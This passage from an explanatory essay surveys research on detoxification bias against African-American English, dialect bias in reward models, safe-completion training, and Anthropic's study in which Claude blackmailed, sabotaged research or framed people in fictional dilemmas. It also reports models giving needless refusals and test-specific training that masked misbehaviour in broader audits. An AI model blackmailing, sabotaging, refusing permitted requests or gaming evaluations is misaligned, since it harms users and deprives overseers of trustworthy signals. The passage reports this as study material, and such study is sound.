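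They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. One of the steering methods raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The original model's perplexity was already about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and the strongest setting of the other steering method raised this ratio to almost 400. When crowdworkers compared the models' writing, the detoxified versions also strayed from the topic more often after prompts in African-American English.

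Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language. Because many toxic comments attack minorities, a classifier also learns to associate the names of these groups with toxicity. All four methods relied on such labels in some way, and applying the methods more strongly made the bias worse.

The other study, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021), trained a model from scratch on data filtered to remove every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold left 22% of the documents. The resulting model was clearly less toxic, and human raters agreed, but it predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions worsened more for text about women than about men, for text about minority ethnic groups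 than about European Americans, and for tweets in African-American English than in white-aligned English. Having less training data would make any model worse, but it doesn't by itself explain these differences.

Perspective API also became a poor guide to the remaining problems. After strong detoxification, people judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless. Of the strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". The classifier also still rated the model's replies to prompts in African-American English as more toxic than its replies to white-aligned prompts, whereas human raters found no clear difference. Training the model further to lower these scores would mainly teach it to avoid the word "gay" and African-American English.

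### Dialect in reward models

Developers now more often train language models with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two replies people would prefer. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a newer name for the same dialect. They used a rule-based program to translate 1,843 prompts into the dialect, along with a better and a worse reply to each.

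All 17 reward models ranked the better reply higher less often after translation into the dialect. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. Some errors favored harmful replies, and others favored needless refusals. When the prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model scored a refusal higher in the standard version but scored a reply that gave the PIN higher after translation. For a question about putting down a sick dog, another model scored a kind and useful answer higher in the standard version but a bare refusal higher in the dialect.

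The reward models also scored the translated replies lower than the originals, and preferred replies in standard English even when the prompt was in the dialect. This could encourage a language model to steer every conversation towards standard English. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what users want. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect trusted a chatbot less when it used the dialect than when it didn't.

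These results are weaker evidence of a general bias against the dialect than they seem, because speakers had rated the program's translations as only moderately natural. On 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally judge. The 17 models are also fairly small, openly available, and from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show whether the reward models used to train current assistants have the same bias.

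### From refusals to safe completions

A policy trained on a filter's verdicts can also learn to treat every case as a yes or no. OpenAI's earlier models learned either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

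For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to safe-completion training, which judges the reply instead of the user. One reward model scores the reply's helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, and another scores its safety, s, from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The reward is their product, h · s. A reply can count as helpful without answering the question, for example by explaining a refusal and suggesting a safe alternative. The scores below are invented to show the effect.

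| Draft reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal without explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General advice within the rules | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Useful answer that slightly breaks a rule | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

This suits soft norms because a small lapse lowers the reward slightly and a serious one removes it entirely. The last row also shows a risk that a mild violation can earn more reward than full compliance. That is reasonable for tact but not for weapons, where even a small amount of real help has to bring the safety score close to zero.

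To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and gave them about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model gave safer replies to ambiguous requests and was about as safe as the other model on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Its remaining violations were also less severe. Among safe replies, its helpfulness was slightly higher for harmless and ambiguous requests and more than one point higher on a four-point scale for malicious ones.

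That last gain is mostly not alarming, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score and awards more points for safety information or a suitable alternative. A model can therefore improve a lot just by refusing more constructively. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 gave similar results, though those two models differ in many other ways. More than half of the prompts concerned illegal activity. Others covered hate speech and private data, but the test provides little evidence about ordinary manners.

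### Teaching the reasons

A policy that has learned a norm itself also has to apply it in situations its training didn't include. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of examples.

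| Further training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which it also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same, with almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The comparison between the second and third rows is the most informative, because both sets of examples show good behaviour in the same kind of situation. The main change was that the replies discussed ethics and values instead of just passing over the chance to misbehave.

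Training on the advice examples worked as well as training on the largest set of dilemmas, with one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the advice examples were much less like the tests. In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave careful advice. The result depended on Claude rewriting each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate, broader audit.

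Optimising a model against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests lowered misbehaviour in the tests but not in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it was trained on.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. None of these were specifically about blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They conclude that combining principles with examples works best.

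This fits Arnold and Scheutz's argument that examples of good behaviour may not reveal the point of a norm. An assistant that has learned why insults hurt may recognise that a patient can quote one in a complaint, even if its training included no such complaint. It might also be less rigid than the models that kept following a rule after new facts had reversed the right action. But Kutasov and colleagues tested for serious misconduct, which people largely agree on, rather than tact.
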